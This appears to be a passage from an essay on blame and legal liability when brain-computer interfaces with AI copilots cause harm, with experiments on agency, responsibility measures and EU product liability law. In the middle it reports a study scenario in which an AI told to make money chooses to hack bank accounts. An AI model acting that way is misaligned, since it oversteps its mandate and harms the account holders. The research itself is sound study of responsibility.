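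Sight mattered less to him than to Evans's participants, probably because he could also feel his hand move. The review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* notes that outside feedback can dominate people's judgements of agency when they get little or none from the body. The user of a robotic arm usually feels nothing from it, so the man in the kettle case would have to rely mainly on what he saw.

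Another experiment with the man with tetraplegia made the comparison that Caspar's study lacked, between movements he triggered himself and movements the stimulator triggered at random. He watched a clock and reported when his hand had moved. His reports were typically about 500 milliseconds too early for the movements he triggered and about 380 milliseconds too early for the random ones. This suggests that perceived timing does reflect whether he meant to move, though he was the only participant.

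Few of these experiments involved even simulated harm. In one that did, Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues' *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements* (2020), people saw a virtual arm move towards a button and rated, among other things, how strongly they felt that they had broken a vase or another object. They moved the arm by imagining the movement or by looking at a flickering button, and in a third condition they only watched it move. The analysis covered 29 healthy women, all of whom had used the brain-computer interfaces with at least 75% accuracy.

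Participants felt the most agency when they imagined the movement. Those with stronger activity in the brain areas that control movement also gave higher ratings of agency and responsibility. Yet their intention and the arm's movement were the same whether they used imagery or their gaze. If this carries over to real devices, a man who selects a kettle by looking at it may feel less responsible for a spill than one who imagines reaching for it, even if they had equal control.

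### What the public and users say

*Thoughts Unlocked by Technology* (Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people in Germany aged 18 to 65. In the survey, 76.1% agreed that the user is responsible for actions carried out through a BCI, and 5.8% disagreed. Most (69.1%) also agreed that such an action is still a human action. Burwell and colleagues report that most BCI researchers surveyed by Nijboer and colleagues also held users responsible.

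Coenen (2022), in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, contrasts the German survey with evidence that actual users tend to deny responsibility for actions that fail or do harm. They may be protecting themselves, since people generally like to blame their failures on something else. But the cursor experiments suggest that users can also deny responsibility sincerely. People feel in control when a movement gets them what they wanted, and most users don't want to hurt anyone, so a harmful movement is likely to feel like the machine's doing.

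Users may also know things about BCIs that the public doesn't. Before the survey, 68.8% of respondents did not know what a BCI was. They then watched a two-minute video in which a paralysed person moved a robotic arm and a woman flew a drone. The statement about responsibility did not mention misread signals, injuries or copilots. Someone could agree with it and still excuse a user whose decoder had failed, so the 76.1% is weak evidence about cases like the kettle.

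Some patients fear that others will hold the device responsible for what the patient does or expresses. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019), a review of social research on BCIs, reports this concern from a study of 15 people with brain stimulators who discussed a possible closed-loop version. If people did hold the device responsible, patients might get less blame but also less credit, for instance if their family attributed a generous decision to the implant.

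### Blaming a person who works with an AI

Onlookers often have to judge an accident without knowing exactly who did what. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied this in four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was a human employee, and the other was an AI in some versions and another person in others. The story did not make clear which of them was at fault.

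In every comparison, participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The effect sizes ranged from d = 0.24 to d = 0.71, where d is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The effect appeared even when participants imagined that they were the employee. In the fourth experiment, they gave themselves 55.6 points of responsibility when working with an AI and 45.3 when working with a person. They gave another employee 64.1 and 55.1, respectively. Working with an AI raised the responsibility they assigned by about the same amount in both cases, but they assigned less to themselves than to others. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all four involved imaginary bank loans. A real loan officer who might lose her job could be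 much less willing to accept responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI was more constrained than a human colleague and therefore assumed the human had more freedom to decide.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, removed the uncertainty about who did what. In their main story, a user told an AI to make money, and the AI did so by hacking bank accounts. In the first experiment, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. The table gives the average ratings out of 100.

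| What happened | Causal role of user | Causal role of AI | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Effect size for blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| User told the AI to make money; the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever had decided to hack. It made almost no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. When the AI had chosen everything, participants still gave the user about 49 points, although the user had only interacted with the AI before it made its decision.

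These results seem to conflict with the bank-loan studies, in which people leaned towards blaming the human, but the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who worked with an AI to one who worked with a person, while Carro and Lagnado compared a user with an AI in the same story. People may assume that the human made the decisions unless told otherwise. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, their results fit the bank-loan studies well. Participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause, even when the human and the AI performed the same action.

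Earlier research also shows no general rule. According to Carro and Lagnado, Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed humans less than automated vehicles. Qiao and colleagues (2025) found little difference between humans and AI in healthcare. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. Some writers worry that the nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control. The bank-loan studies support this worry, but the two driving studies do not.

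In the kettle case, then, blame could depend a good deal on how the accident was described. People who hear only that the man and his robotic arm spilled the water may assume that he chose the kettle, but if they also hear that he wanted the mug and the copilot picked the kettle, they may well blame the copilot.

### Credit for a decision

These experiments concern harm, and people may judge good work differently. Journalists hid their use of AI because they feared their coworkers would think less of them, but that fear isn't evidence that their coworkers would have.

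People who work with an AI may misjudge how much they contributed. Kong points out that most tests of agency concern a movement or its effect, and proposes measuring separately whether people feel that a decision was their own. Suppose a writer asks a language model for three ways to open an article, picks one and types it out herself. A test that measured only whether she felt in control of the typing would not show who chose the opening or who thought of it, and both matter for credit. Her feeling that the decision was her own could also mislead her if the model's suggestion had changed what she wanted to write about.

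### When people blame the human, is the human to blame?

Suppose 80 of 100 people blame the man for scalding his carer. They could still be wrong, because they might not know what he could control or foresee.

The participants in the bank-loan studies had no evidence that the employee behaved worse when working with an AI. If they assumed she could have questioned or overruled it, they would have had a good reason to expect more of her, provided the assumption was true. But the man in the kettle case may have been unable to pull the arm back, even if people assume a human is in charge.

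Anyone who relies on public opinion to show that users are to blame also has to explain why people blame machines. When the AI chose to hack the bank accounts, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated its blame at 74 out of 100. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems can't be morally responsible, these participants were either mistaken or using "blame" loosely, as people do when they blame the weather for a late train.

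People's judgements can also depend on who is mentioned, even when everyone's conduct stays the same. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story included the AI's developer. Participants then saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but did not reduce the AI's causal role. Every AI has a developer, so an accident report that leaves the developer out could make the user look more responsible than they were. Investigators should describe what every party did before they ask anyone to judge.

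Even philosophers who start from our practices of holding people responsible think credit or blame must be fitting, and a judgement that depends on who is mentioned is a poor guide to whether it is. The experiments are more useful for predicting who is likely to be scapegoated and what information might prevent it.

### If it felt like his action, was it?

Feeling in control does not show that someone was in control. Evans's participants claimed control on roughly two in five trials in which the cursor moved randomly. Mehta argues on philosophical grounds that explaining why a user experiences something as an action does not establish whether it is one. If the man sees the arm bring the kettle and feels that he chose it, he may sincerely apologise for a choice the copilot made, so his carer should not treat the apology as proof that the choice was his.

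The absence of the feeling doesn't prove that he did nothing, either. Kong cites research showing that coercion can weaken signs of agency, such as the shortened interval, even when people carry out the action normally. A person who hurts someone on another's orders may feel less strongly that the act is their own, but they still know what they are doing and may be able to refuse.

The feeling matters more for judging what a user could be expected to notice. If the man felt that the arm was following him until the kettle tipped, he had little reason to stop it. If he had felt for several seconds that it wasn't following him, and had a working stop command, we can fairly ask why he didn't use it. A copilot that makes its own decisions feel like the user's removes that warning, so engineers who design it to feel that way should accept more responsibility for mistakes that users fail to catch.

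## Can each party's share of a blended action be measured?

Neither a user's feelings nor onlookers' judgements reliably show who controlled a movement, so some researchers have tried to calculate each party's contribution instead. Their methods measure different things and can give very different scores for the same accident.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the usual test for a cause, which is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test breaks down when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other things would have to change before a particular vote became decisive:

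degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of such changes, and anything that isn't a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate had won by 6 to 5, each of the candidate's six voters would score 1.

Suppose the man commanded the arm forward, the copilot commanded a tilt, and the kettle would not have spilled without both commands. Then k is 0, and each party scores 1. If either command alone would have caused the spill, the man's command makes a difference only after we remove the copilot's, and vice versa, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

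The scores don't have to add up to 1. In the first version they add up to 2, and the carer who put the kettle on the table may well score 1 too. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the spill was entirely the man's doing.

The score also depends on how much detail the model includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model that records only who threw gives each of them a score of 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Suzy 1 and Billy 0. (Suzy's score drops back to 1/2 if we assume that Billy, a perfect shot, could not have missed.) Similarly, if the man and the copilot both sent commands that could have tipped the kettle, their scores may depend on whether the log records which command took effect.

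The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports Gerstenberg and Lagnado's finding that the measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple test of whether each person's contribution was decisive. But people also pay attention to what is unusual. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that allows for this, which helps explain why we would name the tilt as the cause of the spill and not the presence of a table.

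### How much does the person add?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that a score for one past event is of little use to designers, who need to know how much a person will contribute on average. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human share is

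share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is what the whole system does and Y is what the automation computed or recommended. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the result, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Douer and Meyer attribute whatever remains to the person.

Suppose the copilot picks the mug in 50 of 100 reaches and the kettle in the other 50. The man accepts its choice 90 times and diverts the arm to the other object 10 times, five in each direction. The arm still reaches each object half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the copilot's choice is known, the arm has a 10% chance of going to the other object, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The man's share is therefore 47%. If he diverted the arm only twice in 100 reaches, his share would be 14%, and if he never did, it would be 0.

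The formula measures unpredictability, which isn't always the same as control. If the man reversed the copilot's choice every time, his share would also be 0, because anyone who knew the copilot's choice could predict where the arm would go. If noise in the decoder diverted the arm, the formula would count those diversions toward his share.

Brain–computer interfaces pose a more basic problem because the copilot's information isn't independent of the person's. The copilot guesses the man's goal from his own brain signals, whereas Douer and Meyer's worked example assumes that the person and the machine have independent information, as when one sees a target and the other detects its heat. If the copilot always guesses correctly, the man never has to correct it and his calculated share is 0, although he chose every object. A fairer calculation would define Y as what the copilot would have chosen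 from the camera image and its priors alone.

The measure works better for alarms. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied it to an Israeli dairy where an alert signals that a milk container is empty and needs washing. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers the alert for a full container. If the operator follows the alert, detergent ruins milk worth about 5,000 shekels. Checking in person delays production and costs 750 shekels if the alert was correct.

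Because 99.975% of alerts are correct, the operator should always obey. His memory is right nine times out of ten, but even when he remembers the container as full, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.2%. In that case, obeying costs an average of 11 shekels in spoiled milk, while checking costs about 748 in delays. An operator who always obeys adds nothing to the alert, so his share is 0.

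Douer and colleagues then asked five employees about an imaginary operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined a full container. The control-room operator among them assigned him little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him fully responsible. The researchers call these five answers anecdotal. The managers may have had a point, though. In the story, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one usually lasts about four hours, so a quick call to the supervisor would have exposed the error. The calculated share was 0 partly because the model included only two options for the operator, obeying the alert or going to look.

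A larger human share isn't always better. In Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 60 students sorted rectangles into "intact" and "defective" items with help from a red or green light. When the task was hard and the light was accurate, the model predicted a human share of 12%, but the students' actual share was 46%, and they would have done better to follow the light. In the other three conditions, the prediction was within 13 percentage points of the actual share. An engineer who tried to maximise the man's share of control over the robotic arm might therefore make the arm work less well for him.

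The measure is also an average, so a share of 47% across 100 reaches doesn't show how much the man contributed to the reach that scalded his carer.

### How far did one party limit the other?

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how much one party's movement reduces another's safe options. They compare the options the second party actually had with those it would have had if the first had moved as expected:

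score = (safe options if expected − safe options in fact) / safe options if expected

In the paper's main example, a robot turns across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down. The turn removes 30% of the movements that the pedestrian could have made without a collision, so the robot scores 0.3. By slowing down, the pedestrian gives the robot 10% more room and scores −0.1.

George and colleagues designed the measure for separate bodies sharing a space, such as cars and pedestrians, but it can be adapted to a shared arm. Suppose the man can command any speed from −1 (straight back) to 1 (straight towards the kettle), and he avoids the kettle as long as the arm doesn't advance. If the copilot does nothing, half of his commands are safe. Under the blending formula with α at 0.7, a copilot pushing forward at full strength leaves him no safe command, because the arm advances even if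 he commands full reverse. The copilot scores (0.5 − 0) / 0.5 = 1. With α at 0.3, he can keep the arm from advancing by commanding −0.43 or less. About 29% of his range is then safe, and the copilot scores 0.43.

This measure comes closer than the other two to capturing the man's control, because it shows whether he could have prevented the spill. It also gives a restriction more weight when the person had few options to begin with, which seems right for a paralysed user.

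But the score depends heavily on what counts as expected. George and colleagues call the expected action the "move de rigueur", and anyone who performs it scores 0. In the calculation above, we expected the copilot to do nothing. If we had expected it to push towards the most likely object, as its designers intended, it would have scored 0 even with α at 0.7. Someone therefore has to decide how a copilot ought to behave near boiling water before doing the calculation, and that is a large part of deciding whether its designers were at fault.

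The measure also fails when two parties each do enough to cause the harm alone. If two vehicles drive at a stationary one from opposite sides and it can't escape, each scores 0, because the other would have hit it anyway. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each 1/2.

### What the log has to contain

Applying any of these measures to a real accident requires good records. For a robotic arm with a copilot, an investigator would need at least the following, all timestamped by the same clock.

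| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Raw brain signals | Whether the decoder misread the user |
| Decoded command | What the decoder passed on as the user's command |
| Copilot's command and the sensor data behind it | What the copilot was trying to do, and why |
| Weight α at each moment | How much each command counted |
| Software version, including the decoder's learned settings | Which rules to run when reconstructing the movement |

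The log must also record how the arm and the objects moved. Douer and Meyer's measure needs such data from many reaches, not just the one that went wrong.

With these records, an investigator can replay the accident without the copilot. They run the recorded brain signals through the same version of the decoder, set α to 0 and simulate where the arm would have gone. If the copilot had pulled the arm away from the mug the man was steering towards, the simulated arm heads for that mug. If nothing spills in the replay, the spill depended on the copilot's command, which scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

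A single replay may mislead because noise affects both the signals and the arm. An investigator could run the replay 1,000 times with slightly different noise and compare how often the kettle tips with and without the copilot. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a formal method for assigning responsibility when outcomes depend on chance.

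### Why a replay can mislead

The man's commands were partly reactions to what he saw. Suppose that after one second he noticed the arm nearing the kettle and commanded it sharply back. In the replay, with the copilot off, the arm is already moving toward the mug, and the same command pulls it away, although he would not have sent that command in this situation. The replay is most reliable for the first fraction of a second, before he could react.

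Longer use makes this worse. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) describes co-adaptation, in which the user learns to control the system while the decoder learns the user's patterns of brain activity. If the copilot tended to pull the arm left, the man might have learned to aim too far right. A replay without the copilot would then show him missing the mug, although he might have steered well if he had practised without it. The UCLA system also adapted its decoder during use, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

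Experiments suggest that replays can make live control look either worse or better than it is. *Neural Recording Power Optimization Through Machine Learning Guided Resolution Reconfiguration* (2025) compared live control with replays of recorded muscle signals in five people. When the researchers lowered the resolution of the recordings, people came closer to the target live than in the replay at every setting, presumably because they could adjust. When the researchers changed which channels the decoder used, only one person showed a significant difference, and that person did worse live. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that offline tests of speech BCIs can also make a system look too good, for example by letting the decoder use signals from later in the recording.

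It may be impossible to tell from the records how the user adapted. Madduri and colleagues studied co-adaptation using muscle signals. For each successive stretch of data, they estimated a rule linking cursor and target positions to the user's commands, and they treated changes in the rule as evidence that the user had adapted. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) proves that different users can produce the same estimates. One user might follow a fixed rule, while another keeps departing from it in ways that cancel out within each stretch. The estimated rule can also change when the user hasn't, because an updated decoder moves the cursor to different places.

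The proof applies only to these estimates, so a detailed log might still distinguish the two users. But if the man started steering differently after a software update, an investigator could struggle to tell whether he had changed his habits or was reacting in his usual way to an arm that now behaved differently.

Waggoner suggests making small random changes to the decoder and observing how the user responds. This would be reasonable in a training session with an empty kettle. The man could also repeat the task live without the copilot, which would avoid the problem of recorded reactions. However, this would show what he can usually do, not what he would have done that day.

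Engineers could also keep the decoder fixed between dated updates, so that investigators know which version the user was adapting to. Merel and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation can't outperform the best possible fixed decoder once the user has fully learned to use it. But engineers may not find that decoder, and brain signals drift, so a fixed decoder would probably still need regular updates.

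### From causal share to moral share

An investigator who calculates reliable scores despite all this might divide the blame in the same proportions. George and colleagues argue that someone with no causal influence on an outcome can't be blamed for it, so measuring causation is a sensible place to start. The scores can also protect people from unfair blame. If the copilot left the man no command that would have stopped the arm, he has a strong excuse for not stopping it, however responsible he looks to his carer.

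But someone who contributes only slightly to an outcome can still do something gravely wrong. If all 11 members of a company's board vote to sell a robotic arm that they know tips over hot drinks, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 for the decision. If the board had 1,001 members and all of them voted for the sale, each member's degree would be 1/501, but the extra votes would not make anyone's vote less wrong.

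A person can also have a high degree of responsibility for a harm without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1, so they define a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they thought possible. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and each thinks it equally likely that any one of them has the only live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, although only one of them killed him.

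If the man thought his command had a 2% chance of being decisive in causing a spill, and otherwise would not contribute to one, his degree of blame is 0.02. If he had seen the arm tip a cup in one of every five practice runs, he arguably should have put the chance at 20%, which would make his degree of blame 0.2. Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers may argue over whether to use what he believed or what he should have believed.

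This is a clear improvement because it includes the epistemic condition. As Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, it still leaves out the person's intentions and alternatives. Nina, who needs her wheelchair, would get the same score as Rick, who rides his for fun, or someone who hoped to hit a bystander, if they all expected the same risk.

People don't seem to base blame on causal dependence alone. In the version of Carro and Lagnado's story in which an AI told a person to hack bank accounts, participants' counterfactual ratings for the person and the AI did not differ significantly, but they rated the person's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 57. Blaming the person more seems defensible, since the person could have refused.

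The same disagreement arises over credit for written work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents CoTrace, a method for tracing how a person and an AI each shaped the goals and requirements of a joint project, and suggests it could help teachers and others who assess work. Ye objects that a trace can't show whether a contribution was legitimate or should reduce someone's credit. A student who accepted 40 suggestions about punctuation may deserve more credit than one who accepted a single suggestion for the essay's thesis.

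Even a share of zero doesn't settle who is to blame. In the dairy, the operator's zero share meant that his best policy was to obey every alert, so the managers could hardly expect him to catch the rare false one. If they wanted him to catch it, they could have fitted a second sensor or shown on his screen when someone had last filled each container.

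## Who is liable in law when a device misreads its user?

A court can order someone to pay for the carer's burns without calculating anyone's share of the spill. It has to decide whether a person or company meets the conditions for a particular kind of liability. Some of these conditions depend on what the user was thinking, which is hard to establish after an accident with a BCI, while others depend mainly on how the device behaved.

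| Kind of liability | What the prosecutor or claimant must prove | Does it matter who began the movement? |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, such as assault | A voluntary act and a guilty mind | Yes, and it may decide the case |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | Less, because the careless decision may have come earlier |
| Strict liability | That something the defendant answers for caused the harm | Hardly at all |
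| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Only as evidence about the defect |

### An act without a movement

Criminal law requires an act so that courts don't punish people for thoughts alone. If an act has to be a willed bodily movement, a paralysed person who commits a crime through a brain-computer interface may escape criminal liability.

According to Information Age's *What happens to obsolete brain implants*, Allan McCay, who teaches criminal law at the University of Sydney, has examined the problem using a New South Wales law against sharing intimate images without consent. Someone who uploaded such an image by imagining a hand movement would hurt the victim as much as someone who clicked a mouse. Liv (2021), in *Neurolaw*, argues that treating the two offenders differently would be unfair.

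Rainey and colleagues wanted to widen the definition of an act. Liv suggests including the brain activity that starts the movement. Muscles also move because the brain sends them electrical signals, which are physical events that instruments can measure. Another proposal would count the electrical activity inside the device as the act if the device works closely enough with its user.

Liv denies that this would criminalise thoughts, because many offences require a harmful result and proof that the act caused it. This answer works for thoughts that stay in someone's head, but a BCI can turn a stray thought into a cause of harm. In Miller's example, Paul daydreams about throwing water at a colleague, and his prosthetic arms do it. His case would meet both requirements, so he would have to argue that the act was involuntary or that he had no guilty mind to avoid conviction.

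Liv also points out that, to be culpable in law, a person must have been able to act differently, whereas a BCI user may be unable to block a command once they have thought it. Users with less control should therefore be less culpable. Some critics add that brain activity may begin before a person is aware of an intention. Liv replies that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet reported the same about ordinary movements, so this is a problem for criminal law in general.

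The reform would close a loophole for people who deliberately commit crimes through a BCI. It would do little to resolve the kettle case, because the man's brain activity started the reach whether he wanted the kettle or the mug.

### When nobody can tell who began it

Suppose Bob is tried for punching Alex with his robotic arm and says the decoder misread him. In *Legal Liabilities of Users of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2018) applied legal principles, mainly from European civil-law systems, to typical accidents with BCIs. They found that it may remain unclear whether the person or the device initiated a movement, a problem they call an epistemic gap.

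In a criminal trial, this uncertainty helps Bob. The prosecution has to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a log of a strong "punch" signal may not show whether he intended the punch or only pictured it. In a civil claim in a common-law country, Alex only has to show that his account is more likely true than not, so evidence of a heated argument might be enough.

An injured person might be better off not proving that the device's user acted intentionally. In *The Bionic Plaintiff and the Cyborg Defendant*, Billauer (2021) imagines an aunt who runs over her nephew in a wheelchair controlled by a brain-computer interface. If she admits that she meant to nudge him, she is probably liable under US law for all his injuries, including those she never intended. But her insurance policy probably excludes intentional harm, so the nephew could win his case and collect very little.

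Bublitz and colleagues conclude that users will usually be liable despite the epistemic gap, even if a computer controlled the harmful movement and had learned its behaviour on its own. They argue that, for negligence or recklessness, it is enough that the user deployed a machine that could foreseeably behave in unpredictable ways. Even if Bob could not have predicted the punch, he could have predicted that his arm would sometimes move unexpectedly. The court can then examine his decision to wear the arm to an argument, which is much easier to establish than what he was thinking when it moved.

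Taken literally, this would make almost everyone who uses a learning machine negligent whenever it hurts someone. Foreseeing a risk is not enough to make someone negligent, because sensible people take risks that are small or worth taking.

### What a careful user would do

Kiel-Chisholm (2024), in *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, works through these further conditions under Australian law, using the example of a driver with BCI-controlled prosthetic legs who fails to give way at a junction and hits another car. The driver is negligent only if the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and a reasonable person would have taken precautions against it. To decide what a reasonable person would have done, the court considers how likely and serious the harm was, how burdensome the precautions would have been, and how useful the activity was to society.

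Liability depends largely on whom the court treats as the reasonable person. Australian courts hold learner drivers to the same standard as competent ones, so a driver still getting used to the legs might have no excuse. But courts have adjusted the standard for some groups, including children and people with physical disabilities. Kiel-Chisholm suggests comparing the driver with a reasonable person who has a similar BCI, though it is uncertain whether courts will accept this.

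Kiel-Chisholm lists nine things that might have gone wrong. For instance, the decoder might have missed the signal to brake or mistaken it for a command to accelerate, or the leg might have responded too slowly or pushed too gently. In most of these cases, the driver had tried to brake. A court would therefore look at what the driver did beforehand, such as whether they had trained with the legs, learned their limits and left extra time to stop. The driver should also have known how to use any backup hand controls the manufacturer had supplied.

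Billauer is more lenient and thinks the aunt in the wheelchair was probably not negligent, because society expects people to control their actions but not their thoughts. That seems right about the thought itself, but the aunt, like Bob, may have been careless to go near someone who annoyed her if she knew how her device behaved.

These precautions fit the driver better than the man in the kettle case. The man can't switch to hand controls, and practice would not let him stop a tilt that ends before his decoder can recognise a command. He could have asked his carer to move the kettle, but a court may not reasonably expect even that if he did not know the arm might grip the wrong object.

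### Strict liability and disability

Bublitz and colleagues think strict liability is the right standard for civil claims. The carer would have to show that the man's arm caused the burns, but not that he was careless. This avoids the epistemic gap, because he would owe compensation whether he or the copilot started the movement.

Strict liability is harder to defend as fair. If a guest with working arms spilled boiling water on the carer despite taking reasonable care, the guest would usually owe nothing. Under strict liability, the paralysed man would have to pay for the same accident because he needs a machine to lift a kettle. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Bublitz and colleagues also considered, recognises disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others. A rule that makes them pay for accidents when others would not have to is hard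 to reconcile with that.

Bublitz and colleagues suggest that lawmakers should reconsider even negligence liability when a BCI restores a lost function. This is in tension with their preference for strict liability, because a user excused from negligence but held strictly liable would still have to pay damages, even though he would not be accused of carelessness. Insurance could reconcile the two positions if a health service or manufacturer paid the premiums, since the carer would be compensated and the man would not be bankrupted.

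Exempting disabled users from liability altogether could harm them in another way. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* argues that if the law holds people liable for what they do to others through a BCI, it should also let them take responsibility for decisions about themselves. Conversely, if courts treated everything a BCI did as the machine's doing, a bank or hospital might refuse instructions that a customer or patient gave through one.

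It would be fairer for BCI users to owe the same duty of care as everyone else, and for courts to compare them to careful people who rely on similar devices. Someone else should bear the cost of accidents that careful users can't prevent. Burwell and colleagues describe a proposal to treat unintended actions as flaws in the device, which would let the victim seek compensation from the manufacturer.

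### Suing the manufacturer in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December. Older products remain under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

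The Directive lets anyone injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. It expressly counts software as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. If the maker of the robotic arm had bought a defective copilot from another company, the carer could sue both companies, and each could be liable for the full amount.

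A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses, its intended users' needs and how it might change by learning after sale. In the kettle case, the manufacturer of the kitchen arm should expect customers to use it near boiling water, and a person who can't pull the arm back needs it to be especially safe. If the arm used a pouring rule like Muelling and colleagues', which can turn a command to move into a tilt, the carer would have a strong argument that the design was defective.

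The carer still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But once the carer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records, such as the weight α during the reach and the software version. It can also require the company to present them in an understandable form. The court must presume that the arm was defective in any of these situations:

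- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The arm breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight might count as such a rule.
- An obvious malfunction causes the harm during foreseeable use.

If the arm was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. If none of these presumptions applies, but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the carer needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

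"Obvious malfunction" may be less useful to the carer than it sounds. An arm that grips a kettle because the hand passed within an inch of it is working as designed. The carer would do better to argue that the design was unsafe. Disclosure is also difficult, because the records would contain the man's brain signals and he might not be a party to the case. Courts must consider other people's interests in confidentiality, but the Directive's articles do not mention brain data.

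Under a provision particularly important for blended actions, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim when a defect and the third party's conduct together cause the harm. If the man steered carelessly and the copilot was defective, the manufacturer would owe the carer full compensation, though national law might let it recover some of the money from him. The court would not have to work out their shares first. It could reduce the compensation if the carer was partly at fault, for instance by knowingly leaving the kettle in the arm's path. If the man had scalded himself, his own carelessness could reduce his compensation in the same way.

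A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. But it can't do so if the defect came from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A company whose overnight update made the copilot more aggressive would therefore remain liable for a resulting defect.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This "development risk" defence reopens part of Matthias's responsibility gap. Because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, whatever the company itself knew, it wouldn't protect a company that never tested its arm with hot liquids. It might protect one whose copilot failed in a way that nobody could have anticipated. Parziale, writing about AI in medical devices, is concerned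 about the first victims of such unknown risks and asks whether these products need strict liability. Member states may keep existing exceptions to the defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them.

### What the Directive leaves out

İpek and colleagues argue that the Directive still suits stable products with identifiable technical faults better than it suits AI-driven BCIs. They identify three problems: the algorithm has value judgements built into it, the device keeps adapting after sale, and responsibility is spread across a long chain of people. They propose more transparency and traceability, along with insurance.

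The concern about adaptation seems somewhat overstated, because under the Directive courts must consider learning after sale and manufacturers remain responsible for software they control. The point about value judgements is stronger. A company that sets the machine's share of control at 0.7 may help most users complete more tasks while making it harder for them to reverse a mistake. No component has failed, so a court would have to decide how much control users are entitled to keep.

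İpek and colleagues also say that the law doesn't reliably protect interests such as autonomy and mental integrity. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used only for work. Patient X, whose stimulator made her euphoric, could claim if doctors recognised the effect as psychological damage, but probably not for the mere loss of control over her moods. The friend who hired a roofer because a speech BCI said "I'll pay for it" lost only money, and so would have no claim under the Directive.

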